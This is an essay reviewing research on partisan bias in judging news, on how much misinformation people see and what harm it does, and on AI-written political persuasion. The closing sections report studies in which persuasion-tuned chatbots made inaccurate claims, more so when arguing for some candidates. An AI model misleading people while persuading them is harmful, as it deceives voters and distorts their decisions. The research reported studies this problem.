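The result has replicated poorly. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one independent team in Australia that reproduced it, six papers that failed to, and three with mixed results. Kahan and Peters had replied that small, unrepresentative samples might explain such failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore checked with one of the original researchers that a nationally representative panel was good enough, then recruited 2,355 people from it. They used the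 numbers from the original study and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the pattern was if anything the reverse of Kahan's. Politics changed accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

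Rand had a stake in the dispute, but the team preregistered the test. The results count against the claim that numerate people are the most biased, though not against motivated reasoning. Political agreement still made a difference of 8.1 points after Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' prior beliefs about each topic. Some of that difference may reflect beliefs that their measure missed.

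### Reflection and news headlines

Researchers who study belief in news usually measure careful thinking with the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 participants judged headlines 256,337 times. Reflection was strongly associated with discernment, which averaged 1.19 and rose by 0.66 for each unit of reflection on the scale of the paper's statistical model. More reflective people were also somewhat more sceptical of all headlines.

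Political agreement made people more inclined to call a headline true (by 0.29) but had no clear effect on discernment. This partisan bias was larger among more reflective people, by 0.16 per unit of reflection. The discernment result supports Pennycook and Rand, but the bias result supports a weak version of Kahan's view.

The practical effect depends on the kind of headline. Combining the model's estimates gives the approximate share of headlines that people would call true if they were half a unit below or above average in reflection, and if the headlines were half a unit more or less congenial than average:

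| | Less reflective | More reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial, true | 73% | 80% |
| Congenial, false | 39% | 23% |
| Uncongenial, true | 64% | 66% |
| Uncongenial, false | 33% | 15% |

More reflective people would believe far fewer false headlines, including those that suit their politics. But they would be hardly any better at accepting true headlines that don't suit their politics, because their extra scepticism and bias cancel out most of the gain from better discernment.

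Sultan and colleagues urge caution about the extra bias because the effect is small and because large, representative studies have failed to find similar effects. The finding is also only a correlation. Reflective people may follow politics more closely and have firmer prior beliefs, which would increase their partisan bias even if they never used their reasoning to defend their side.

Experiments that vary how long people think give better evidence about cause. Sultan and colleagues' earlier paper on time pressure describes one by Bago and others, in which participants first judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a distracting task, then reconsidered them with no time limit. Their second answers were more accurate for both congenial and uncongenial news, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. In Sultan and colleagues' own experiment, a six-second limit lowered discernment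 from 1.44 to 1.17, but political agreement affected judgments with or without the limit. Thinking longer thus seems to improve discernment but not to remove partisan bias, which appears even under time pressure.

Formal education did not clearly improve discernment in the pooled experiments. The estimate was 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.13, and more educated people were slightly more likely to call any headline true. Older people had better discernment and were more sceptical, although other research finds they share more false news. Older people who take online surveys may also be unusually good with computers.

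### When ability widens the gap

In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning ability outside the United States. In 2023, they gave 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK a paid quiz of 16 two-choice questions, most of them on immigration, climate change, inequality and science. The researchers used people's opinions on each topic, instead of their party, to decide which correct answers suited them. Participants also took a short intelligence test based on visual patterns.

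The quiz was so hard that participants got only 50.5% right on average, about the same as guessing. They answered 40.5% of questions correctly when the truth went against their opinion and 18 percentage points more when it agreed. More intelligent and more educated people did better on both kinds of question. But people at the highest levels of both intelligence and education scored only about 20 points higher than people at the lowest, roughly the same as the difference made by the truth agreeing with a participant's opinion.

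Cefala and colleagues call the 18-point gap motivated reasoning, but under their theory it could come from either wishes or prior beliefs. They contrast it with a gap of about 2 points in an easier American quiz, and suggest that hard questions leave more room for bias. Bayes' rule also predicts a larger gap on hard questions, because people should rely more on prior beliefs when they are less able to tell true from false.

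Across all topics, neither intelligence nor education clearly changed the size of the gap. The results differed by topic:

- On science, each additional level of education, on a five-level scale, widened the gap by 4.1 points.
- On immigration, each level narrowed it by 4.5 points.
- On inequality, each additional point on the intelligence test narrowed it by 1.4 points.

The researchers suggest that views about science are a bigger part of educated people's identity, and they found that people with higher ability held stronger opinions on science. A less critical explanation is that these people have learned to trust experts. That habit usually makes them right in daily life, but it would make them wrong on the half of the science questions where the right answer went against mainstream expert opinion. Their gap between congenial and uncongenial questions would then be large even if they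 had no wish to defend their views.

### Traits that predict discernment but not bias

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* looks more broadly at what kind of person believes false news. Tyler Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits in two studies. In the first, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged political headlines. In the second, 222 Americans and Britons who were for or against COVID-19 vaccines judged statements about the vaccines.

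Four traits predicted discernment in both studies: cognitive reflection, actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views), conspiracy mentality (a tendency to suspect secret plots) and a tendency to find profundity in meaningless sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with discernment and with partisan bias, which in the vaccine study means bias towards one's own view of vaccines.

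| | Discernment, politics | Discernment, vaccines | Bias, politics | Bias, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Finding nonsense profound | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.14 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The researchers expected ten of the 15 traits to predict partisan bias, but none did so reliably. If people are biased because they need to protect their self-image or their place in a group, bias should be greater among those with low self-esteem or a strong need to belong. If bias comes from firm prior beliefs, it should be greater among narcissists and smaller among people who readily admit they might be wrong. The results did not consistently support either explanation. The link between conspiracy mentality and bias about vaccines disappeared once the researchers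 controlled for whether participants favoured vaccines.

Correlations from samples of this size have a margin of error of about 0.12 or 0.13, so the studies may have missed weak links. Bias may also not be much of a personal trait. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, 1,359 Germans judged claims about two topics, climate and energy, and migration and security. People who leaned left or right on one topic tended to lean the same way on the other (r = 0.35), but the strength of their bias on one barely predicted its strength on the other (r = 0.10). If the same person can be very biased about migration and hardly biased about energy, no personality test will predict their bias well.

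The same German data give little support to either side of the dispute over careful thinking. People who knew more about politics had slightly stronger biases (r = 0.15), and education made no difference (r = 0.01).

### Confidence in one's own judgment

In a Pew survey that Cefala and colleagues cite, 84% of Americans were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise false news. Cefala and colleagues tested whether such confidence stops people from learning. After the 16-question quiz, participants guessed that they had got 9.1 questions right on average, while the true average was 8.1.

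Participants then took the quiz again, knowing that each question now came with a report that had a 75% chance of naming the correct answer. If a report contradicted her answer, a participant who wanted to be right should have switched unless she was more than 75% sure. Participants estimated that they had been right about 57% of the time, so they should usually have switched, but they did so in only 31% of cases. Their average score rose to 9.3, while following every report would have given an expected score of 12.

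Cefala and colleagues predicted that overconfident people would switch less, but found no such relationship in the full sample. Among people who had estimated their score correctly or too high, switching fell by about 1 percentage point for each question by which they overestimated it. Among those who had underestimated their score, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction. Overconfidence is at most a small part of the explanation, since even people who judged their score correctly should have followed the reports more often.

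Participants were also 3.6 points less likely to give up an answer that suited their opinion than one that did not. This difference is small compared with their general reluctance to change any answer.

People can also be overconfident about their side. Schwalbe and colleagues found that believing one's own political side to be more objective was among the best predictors of partisan bias in judgments of headlines about Trump. This fits the model by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, in which readers go wrong because they assume that their own reasoning is unbiased. But partisan bias could instead lead people to see their side as more objective. Someone who believes most of the news that favours her side will conclude that her side is usually right, and may then call it objective.

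### Left and right

In the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, Republicans were on average worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones (discernment, β = −0.42) and slightly more inclined to call headlines true. Both groups strongly favoured their own side's news, with no clear difference between them in this partisan bias.

The difference in discernment is smaller than some differences unrelated to politics. For example, participants recruited through Mechanical Turk scored 0.60 higher than those recruited through Lucid, another platform.

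Partisan bias may grow when an election is near. Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation* (2024) describes research by Angelucci, Gutmann and Prat, who surveyed 10,094 Americans between 2018 and 2022. Participants earned $1 for each true story they picked out from a mix of true and false ones. According to the researchers' model, people are normally 4% more likely to choose the true story when it favours their party, but just before the 2020 presidential election they were 11% more likely to. The bias grew on both sides, but more on the right. Since the comparison involves only one election, it can't show whether Republicans generally react more strongly to elections or did so because of what was at stake for them in 2020.

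Comparisons of discernment are harder to interpret because false claims do not favour both parties equally. Garrett and Bond (2021) repeatedly asked a panel of Americans about political claims then spreading widely on social media. Conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true claims from false ones. But the widely shared true claims mostly favoured the left, while the false ones more often favoured the right.

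An imbalance of this kind can make two equally biased people look very different. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both judge headlines at the rates in the worked example from Stein and colleagues (68.1% of true and 52.1% of false headlines accepted if congenial, 40.0% and 26.2% if not). Now suppose that 80% of the true headlines favour Democrats and 80% of the false ones favour Republicans:

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Discernment (d') |
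|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 62% | 31% | 0.80 |
| Republican | 46% | 47% | −0.03 |

The Republican seems unable to tell true news from false, although she has the same skill and bias as the Democrat. If the imbalance were reversed, their scores would be too.

This cannot be the whole explanation for the difference that Sultan and colleagues found, because many researchers balance their headlines between the parties, and the statistical model also accounted for how well each headline suited each participant's politics. But the supply of false claims can affect even a balanced test. Familiar headlines seem much truer, and Sultan and colleagues cite evidence that Republicans see more articles from unreliable websites. Republicans may therefore have seen more of the false headlines, or similar ones, before the experiment. Researchers also have to find equal numbers of false stories favouring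 each party. If fewer false stories favour Democrats, the ones researchers find may be less convincing.

The choice of fact-checker may matter too. Cefala and colleagues cite a study which found that six French fact-checkers were less likely to check organisations and people close to their own politics, and more likely to agree with them. If American fact-checkers behave similarly and lean left, researchers who rely on them would have too few false stories that appeal to Democrats.

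A balanced test compares two groups' skills more fairly, but a sample of the claims that actually circulate better predicts how many false beliefs each group will end up with. Republicans could do worse on a test that uses such a sample because of what political campaigns and media outlets give them to read, even if they were just as good at judging it.

Some evidence points to news sources. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* reports that in the United States and Canada, but not in the UK, people who trusted conservative outlets more tended to hold more false beliefs about the disease. Among Americans, being conservative no longer predicted false beliefs once the researchers controlled for trust in particular outlets. The outlets may have caused the false beliefs, or people who already held these beliefs may have come to trust the outlets that repeated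 them.

Sultan and colleagues also found that discernment was higher in experiments that showed each headline's source, and that the difference was larger among Republicans. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans simply trust the wrong outlets, since seeing the source should then have helped them less.

### Claims about Russia in 19 countries

Most of these experiments took place in the United States, where much of politics is a choice between two parties. People may take sides in a war between other countries for reasons other than party. Respondents to the 19-country survey in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* judged ten statements about Russia's war against Ukraine.

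The researchers measured discernment as the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen true statement as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Country averages ranged from 0.56 in Greece to 0.63 in Switzerland, all slightly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

Countries differed more in which statements people were ready to believe. Participants overall leaned strongly towards disbelief when a statement favoured Russia (c = 0.66) and were almost neutral when it went against Russia (c = 0.04). This gap of 0.62 is nearly as large as the partisan bias in the American experiments, although the two sets of statements may not have been equally plausible. People in Greece and Serbia were the least sceptical of pro-Russian statements. In Serbia the usual pattern reversed, and people judged anti-Russian statements in a more one-sided way than pro-Russian ones.

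People in countries with a freer press were better at judging pro-Russian statements, but they were also more inclined to disbelieve all of them. That may have been sensible if most of the pro-Russian claims they came across were false, though it would still have led them to reject true reports that favoured Russia. A free press therefore does not guarantee even-handed judgment when most of the media and political leaders take the same side.

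Individual news habits mattered little. The heaviest newspaper readers scored 0.016 higher in discernment than people who never read newspapers, other things being equal, and the heaviest users of messaging services for news scored 0.016 lower than non-users. Support for Russia's position mattered more. The strongest supporters scored 0.042 lower than those who rejected it completely, and their judgments were also more one-sided.

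### Party and values in multi-party systems

Party and political values are easier to separate in Germany than in the United States, because German voters with similar values can choose between several parties. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* compared each participant's accuracy on claims whose correct answer suited the left with their accuracy on claims whose correct answer suited the right. It then tested how well party and values predicted which side a participant's errors favoured.

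Party alone explained 28% of the differences between people in this measure. Political values explained 44%, and adding party raised the total by only 2 percentage points, so values accounted for most of what party explained. The strongest predictors were concern about sustainability, opposition to immigration and attachment to tradition.

These results do not show that deep values matter more than group loyalty. The researchers measured values by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "Climate change worries me" and whether growing numbers of foreigners worried them, and the claims participants had to judge were also about climate and migration. Someone who believes that migrants commit many crimes will both worry about migration and accept claims that fit that belief, so these answers probably measure prior beliefs as well as values. The researchers also placed all the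 parties on a single left-right scale, which treats Greens and Social Democrats as the same.

People's opinions on an issue may still predict what they find congenial better than their political labels do. In the quiz by Cefala and colleagues, only 53% of left-wing participants held consistently pro-immigration views, while 37% were neutral and 11% were against immigration. The measured bias was smaller when the researchers classified people by their place on the left–right scale instead of by their opinions, because this assigned many people a side on issues where they had none.

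## What this implies for the harm disinformation does

A participant who calls a false headline true in an experiment has harmed nobody. The argument that disinformation does great harm by exploiting people's trust in congenial news needs four premises:

1. People believe false news that suits their politics.
2. Enough people see it to matter.
3. It changes what they believe or do, and does not just confirm what they already thought.
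4. More or cheaper false news, including AI-written news, leads to more harm.

Disinformation may do only modest harm even if each premise is partly true, because the people who most readily believe a false story are often the least likely to change their behaviour because of it.

### Belief in false news that suits one's politics

The experiments described so far leave little doubt that people believe false news that suits them. In the worked example from Stein and colleagues, participants accepted 52% of the false claims that suited their politics, and most of the partisan gap remained when wrong answers cost them money.

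But partisan bias accounts for only about a quarter of that 52%, since participants who applied the same acceptance threshold to all news would still have accepted 38.5%. The bias that helps a campaign with its own supporters also makes it harder to win over its opponents' supporters.

Experiments that show each headline once may understate how much people believe claims repeated in a sustained campaign. Van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition makes statements seem truer, even when they contradict what people know, and that the first few repetitions have the largest effect.

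### How many people see false news

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see. They reviewed studies that had measured what people view:

| What researchers measured | Share from untrustworthy sources | How unevenly people saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election | 5.9% | The 20% with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites |
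| Political links seen on Twitter in the 2016 US campaign | 6.7% | 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures |
| Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% | – |
| Americans' whole media diet, including television | 0.1% | – |

If 1% of users account for 80% of exposures to dubious links, the average user in that 1% sees about 400 times as many as the average user in the other 99%. The typical Twitter user therefore saw far fewer of these links than the overall share suggests.

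Large totals can mislead for the same reason. Facebook reported that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Counts of likes and shares also exaggerate exposure. In a US study that Budak and colleagues cite, "fake news" sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. The 960,000 reactions, shares and comments on the Pope story therefore don't reliably show how many people read it.

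The exposure figures also have weaknesses. Most of the researchers classified whole websites, which counts accurate stories on unreliable sites as false and misses false stories on reliable ones. They mostly could not see what people viewed inside phone apps. Nearly all the data come from the United States and Western Europe, and Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false content. In 2020, only 13% of the hours that Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States.

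The data are also old. The newest platform figures in the review are from the first quarter of 2023, when the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the US together received 0.04% of all views. That was only a few months after ChatGPT's release, so we can learn almost nothing from these figures about exposure to AI-written news. Researchers may struggle to update them because, according to *Misinformed about misinformation*, platforms have been closing programmes that shared data with outsiders, particularly in the Global South.

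### Confirming a view and changing one

Many people can believe a false story without it changing much, if most of them already held the view it supports. Suppose a false story about a Democratic senator reaches a million voters, most of them Republicans. The belief rates below come from the worked example, with the single-threshold rate used for independents. The rates at which believers change their votes are invented.

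| | Readers | Believe the story | Believers who change their vote | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 700,000 | 364,000 (52%) | 1 in 1,000 | 364 |
| Independents | 200,000 | 76,000 (38%) | 3 in 100 | 2,280 |
| Democrats | 100,000 | 26,000 (26%) | 1 in 100 | 260 |

Republicans make up 78% of the believers but account for only 13% of the changed votes. On these assumptions, another 100,000 independent readers would add as many changed votes as another 2.2 million Republican readers. A headline experiment would find the story most convincing to Republicans, even though it hardly affects their votes.

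Disinformation can still do harm when it only confirms what people already believe. A supporter who becomes surer that the senator is corrupt may give money, vote when she would otherwise have stayed at home, or harass the senator's staff. She may also be harder to correct later.

Evidence about actual audiences is more limited than evidence from experiments, and most of it shows little change in political views. The Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 reached mainly Republicans, and 1% of users received 70% of the exposures. Researchers found no association between seeing the tweets and changes in attitudes or voting. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, consenting users switched to a chronological feed for three months. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the normal feed, but showed no measurable change across a range of political attitudes. They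 also saw less content from politically like-minded sources, which may have offset any effect of the untrustworthy content.

Results like these can rule out large effects, but not small ones that could still decide a close election. A simple randomised experiment would need about four million people in each group to detect a shift of 0.1 percentage points in an evenly split vote. Researchers would need fewer people if they also measured earlier preferences, but still far more than most studies have.

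The evidence for changed behaviour is stronger in health. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an Italian study that found media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunisation. In a randomised trial in the UK and the US, reading five social media posts with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines slightly reduced the number of people who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. Across 166 countries between 2000 and 2018, a one-point increase on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a year-on-year drop in vaccination rates of about two percentage points.

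The last result is a correlation, which could arise because foreign governments spread disinformation where trust in vaccines is already falling. One meta-analysis also found that people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted whether they later believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19, perhaps because some adopted beliefs to justify what they were already doing. Still, the Italian study and the trial show that false claims can change decisions. Health may differ from elections because many parents have no settled view of a particular vaccine, while most voters chose a side long before seeing a story about a candidate.

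### The Facebook vaccine study

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined real exposure data with experiments on persuasion. They first showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The best predictor of that change was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for one's health.

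The researchers then used ratings from other participants and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They weighted each prediction by the number of people who saw the link. The table combines their results with figures reported by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service.

| | Flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation | Not flagged, but sceptical of vaccines |
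|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions per US user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The flagged stories had more effect on each person who saw them, but few people did. In the survey experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 points. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so even if every view of a flagged story came from a different person, only one user in 27 saw one. Averaged over all users, the 1.5-point drop is about 0.06 points, close to the researchers' estimate.

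The *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor who died after his vaccination received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Readers could draw the wrong conclusion from it without any party loyalty.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content. A 2.28-point fall in vaccination intentions among 233 million users comes to about 5.3 million people, so this estimate implies that a little over half of those who lost the intention to get vaccinated went unvaccinated as a result.

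The study used view counts from a real audience, but it measured persuasion in survey participants who had just read a headline they did not choose. To estimate the total effect, the researchers had to assume that the headlines were as persuasive on Facebook and that their effects lasted until people decided about the vaccine. Some people who saw the most sceptical stories had probably already decided against it. The 46-fold gap between the two kinds of story is more reliable than the total because such errors would affect the estimates for both kinds.

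The gap is also not a comparison between false stories and true ones, because fact-checkers examine only some of what circulates. Websites that raters considered low in credibility received 5.1% of the 2.7 billion views, about 16 times as many as the flagged links, and some of their stories were presumably false too. Flagging may also have kept the audience for the worst stories small, so their low reach does not show that moderation was unnecessary.

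### The dispute over how much harm there is

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate in which a second commentary in Nature called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. The psychologist Sander van der Linden replied "Absolutely not" when asked in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) whether the crisis was overblown.

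Van der Linden also co-wrote the fullest reply to the sceptics, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), with Ecker, Tay and colleagues. They argue that misinformation is common enough to matter under a reasonably inclusive definition. They also reject the claim that it has no causal influence on important political or behavioural outcomes, arguing that it does affect important beliefs and behaviour.

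Much of the disagreement about how common disinformation is stems from how it is defined. Budak and colleagues reviewed exposure to false and extremist content, which researchers mostly identified by its source. That definition excludes the *Chicago Tribune* story and most slanted but accurate partisan news. Ecker and colleagues favour a wider definition. The Facebook study supports that choice, but it also supports the sceptics' point that outright false news had a small audience. A wider definition also includes ordinary journalism with careless headlines, which weakens any claim that the problem lies with liars and hoax sites.

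The two sides are closer on causes than their titles suggest. Budak and colleagues say that nobody has produced compelling evidence for the sweeping harms that politicians and journalists describe, though they do not claim that misinformation is harmless. They also say that the total effect of social media on society is probably impossible to measure. If it is, the lack of compelling evidence is not very reassuring. Ecker and colleagues can point to experiments in which false claims change beliefs and intentions, but these experiments do not establish how large the effect is across a country.

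False news can contribute to harm even when deeper problems, such as distrust of institutions, lead people to believe it. Calling it only a symptom of those problems, as some sceptics do, therefore does not show that it is harmless. Suppose a mother refuses a vaccine because she distrusts doctors and has read a false story about side effects, and neither alone would have been enough. Then both caused the refusal, and removing the story would have prevented it.

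The evidence supports Budak and colleagues' view that the typical person in a rich democracy sees little false news, but it also supports Ecker and colleagues' view that low average exposure does not mean the harm is small.

### Committed groups

Averages hide the people who see the most false news. A national opinion survey would not detect a false story that drove a hundred people to violence. Budak and colleagues regard the heaviest consumers as the main danger, and cite evidence linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest.

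These people mostly look for such content themselves. On YouTube, viewers of extremist channels were more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand, and they often arrived through subscriptions or links on other sites. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. David Rothschild, one of the sceptical researchers, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

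For people already committed to a view, the harm may be that disinformation reinforces it. A false story may give a man who already hates migrants a target or a reason to act now, even if it doesn't change his opinion. Removing such content is difficult because the demand remains. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the far-right site Parler went offline. Its users moved to similar sites, and researchers found no discernible fall in the total consumption of fringe content.

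### Falsehoods from politicians

Exposure studies that count visits to dubious websites also miss falsehoods that come from politicians and reach the public through television and mainstream news. In the 2024 presidential campaign, Donald Trump and JD Vance promoted a false story that Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Trump repeated it in a televised debate, where viewers could hear it without visiting a hoax site. Foreign governments also spread falsehoods. The Hill's *Disinformation from adversaries and Americans swamped 2024 election* mentions fake Russian videos, including one about Kamala Harris's supposed involvement in a hit-and-run.

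Córdoba-Cabús and Casero-Ripollés (2026), in *Actors of Disinformation*, examined 374 claims about that election that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had found false. People in both parties spread these claims, but Republicans spread more. Most of the claims attacked opponents, while some were meant to boost the speaker's own candidate, especially Trump. The researchers conclude that those responsible used disinformation openly, as a deliberate campaign strategy.

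The sample cannot fully support that conclusion. A fact-check can show that a claim is false, but seldom that the speaker knew it was. PolitiFact also chooses which claims to check, so the difference between the parties reflects its choices as well as the politicians' behaviour. And the researchers counted claims, not how many people heard or believed them.

Still, politicians have an advantage over hoax sites because their supporters know and trust them, and journalists have to report what they say. A false claim from a party leader can therefore reach both committed supporters, who are inclined to believe it, and undecided voters, who would never have looked for it.

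It is unclear whether such claims changed the result in 2024. In Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative*, Darrell West argues that they shaped how voters saw the candidates, but accepts that harsh judgments about inflation and immigration also hurt Harris. The pet story received enormous coverage, but people who believed it may already have been hostile to immigration. To find out whether the story changed their views, researchers would need to know what the same voters thought before they heard it.

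### Lost trust in true news

Fear of false news can make people doubt true reports. In headline experiments, people doubt true headlines at least as often as they believe false ones. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, many times more than any of the measured shares above.

Readers who overestimate how much news is false will put too little trust in accurate stories. Suppose 5% of the stories in a reader's feed are false, and she sees one with features that are three times as common in true stories as in false ones. She should be 98% confident that it is true, but if she thinks 65% of stories are false, she will be only 62% confident. Budak and colleagues suggest that exaggerated warnings could add to this distrust. The distrust also benefits politicians, because people who expect most news to be false will more easily dismiss an accurate report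 of a scandal.

### Whether cheaper falsehoods find more readers

AI has made it much cheaper to write false news. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about this were overblown. They pointed out that the internet already held far more false news than anyone could read, yet most people read very little of it, and the small group who wanted it could already find plenty. If demand limits how much false news people read, ten times as many false articles will mostly divide the same readers among them.

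They also argued that people who produce false news could already write convincing articles and edit photographs, but many did not bother because crude fakes worked well enough with a willing audience. Earlier research, they added, had found little benefit in tailoring a message to each reader, and the producer still had to get the reader's attention.

What happened after Parler closed supports the view that demand matters. But the argument is weaker where false news is scarce. Few people will have written a hoax about a particular town council or an event from an hour ago, or in a language with few speakers. If false news took little effort to write, it could fill those gaps. It could also provide a steady supply of new claims that nobody has checked, and Stein and colleagues found that people readily believe new claims that suit them. Nobody seems to have measured how large an audience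 such material would attract.

AI-written text can persuade people, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports. The evidence on tailoring messages to the reader is more mixed. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political adverts were more effective when they matched a person's personality. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

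The largest test suggests that personalisation has a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about political issues. Some models knew the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others also had details such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion, compared with an average effect of roughly nine points.

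A propagandist can still make use of a reader's politics. When Feroz and Kunst's model rephrased liberal headlines in a conservative style, conservatives trusted them slightly more. Political agreement with a claim has a much larger effect on belief than this rephrasing did, and a propagandist can exploit it without AI by choosing claims that suit the audience's politics.

### Chatbots that argue

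Conversations with chatbots are the stronger challenge to the demand argument, because they can change the minds of people who start out opposed. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Their figures imply that the message moved opinions by about seven points on a 100-point scale and the conversation by about ten. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later.

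The models were most persuasive when instructed to offer facts and evidence. This raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when they were simply instructed to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was instructed to use information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation had about one inaccurate claim.

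The falsehoods do not appear to have caused the extra persuasion. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to fabricate information than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use facts. A propagandist therefore gains nothing from lying where facts would do, but a model built to persuade may mislead people even if nobody intends it to.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a small open model that can run on a laptop moved opinions by about nine points instead of six, as much as a version of GPT-4o did. Restrictions by the big AI companies would not stop a campaign that used such a model.

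Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real elections and published the results in Nature in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them. Supporters of the chatbot's candidate became slightly firmer, while opponents moved more. Rand told Scientific American that the average shift was a couple of percentage points, "not a huge effect" but bigger than one would expect from campaign adverts. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* gives nearly four points, probably because its figure is for opponents only.

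The team found similar effects in experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for their rivals, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

These results suggest that partisans can accept information that doesn't suit them. Headline experiments show that people distrust a short claim that goes against their views, but a chatbot can answer their doubts with more facts. The chatbots' tone may also have helped, since Lin and colleagues told them to be respectful and Kim found that partisans accept opposing evidence when the setting is civil.

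### AI against expert humans

A campaign could hire people to have these conversations, so the effect of AI depends partly on how persuasive it is compared with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders on British policy issues. They measured how far each moved people's agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, relative to a non-political chat.

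| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

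The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short replies at human speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. On social media or WhatsApp, where messages are short, AI may lose much of its lead. But it would still match some of the best debaters in the world there, at a tiny fraction of the cost and in as many conversations as a campaign could start, so its low cost should worry people more than any superhuman skill.

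The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People may therefore over-trust a chatbot because they take a large number of specific claims as a sign of a strong case, a reason unrelated to political party.

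### From paid volunteers to voters

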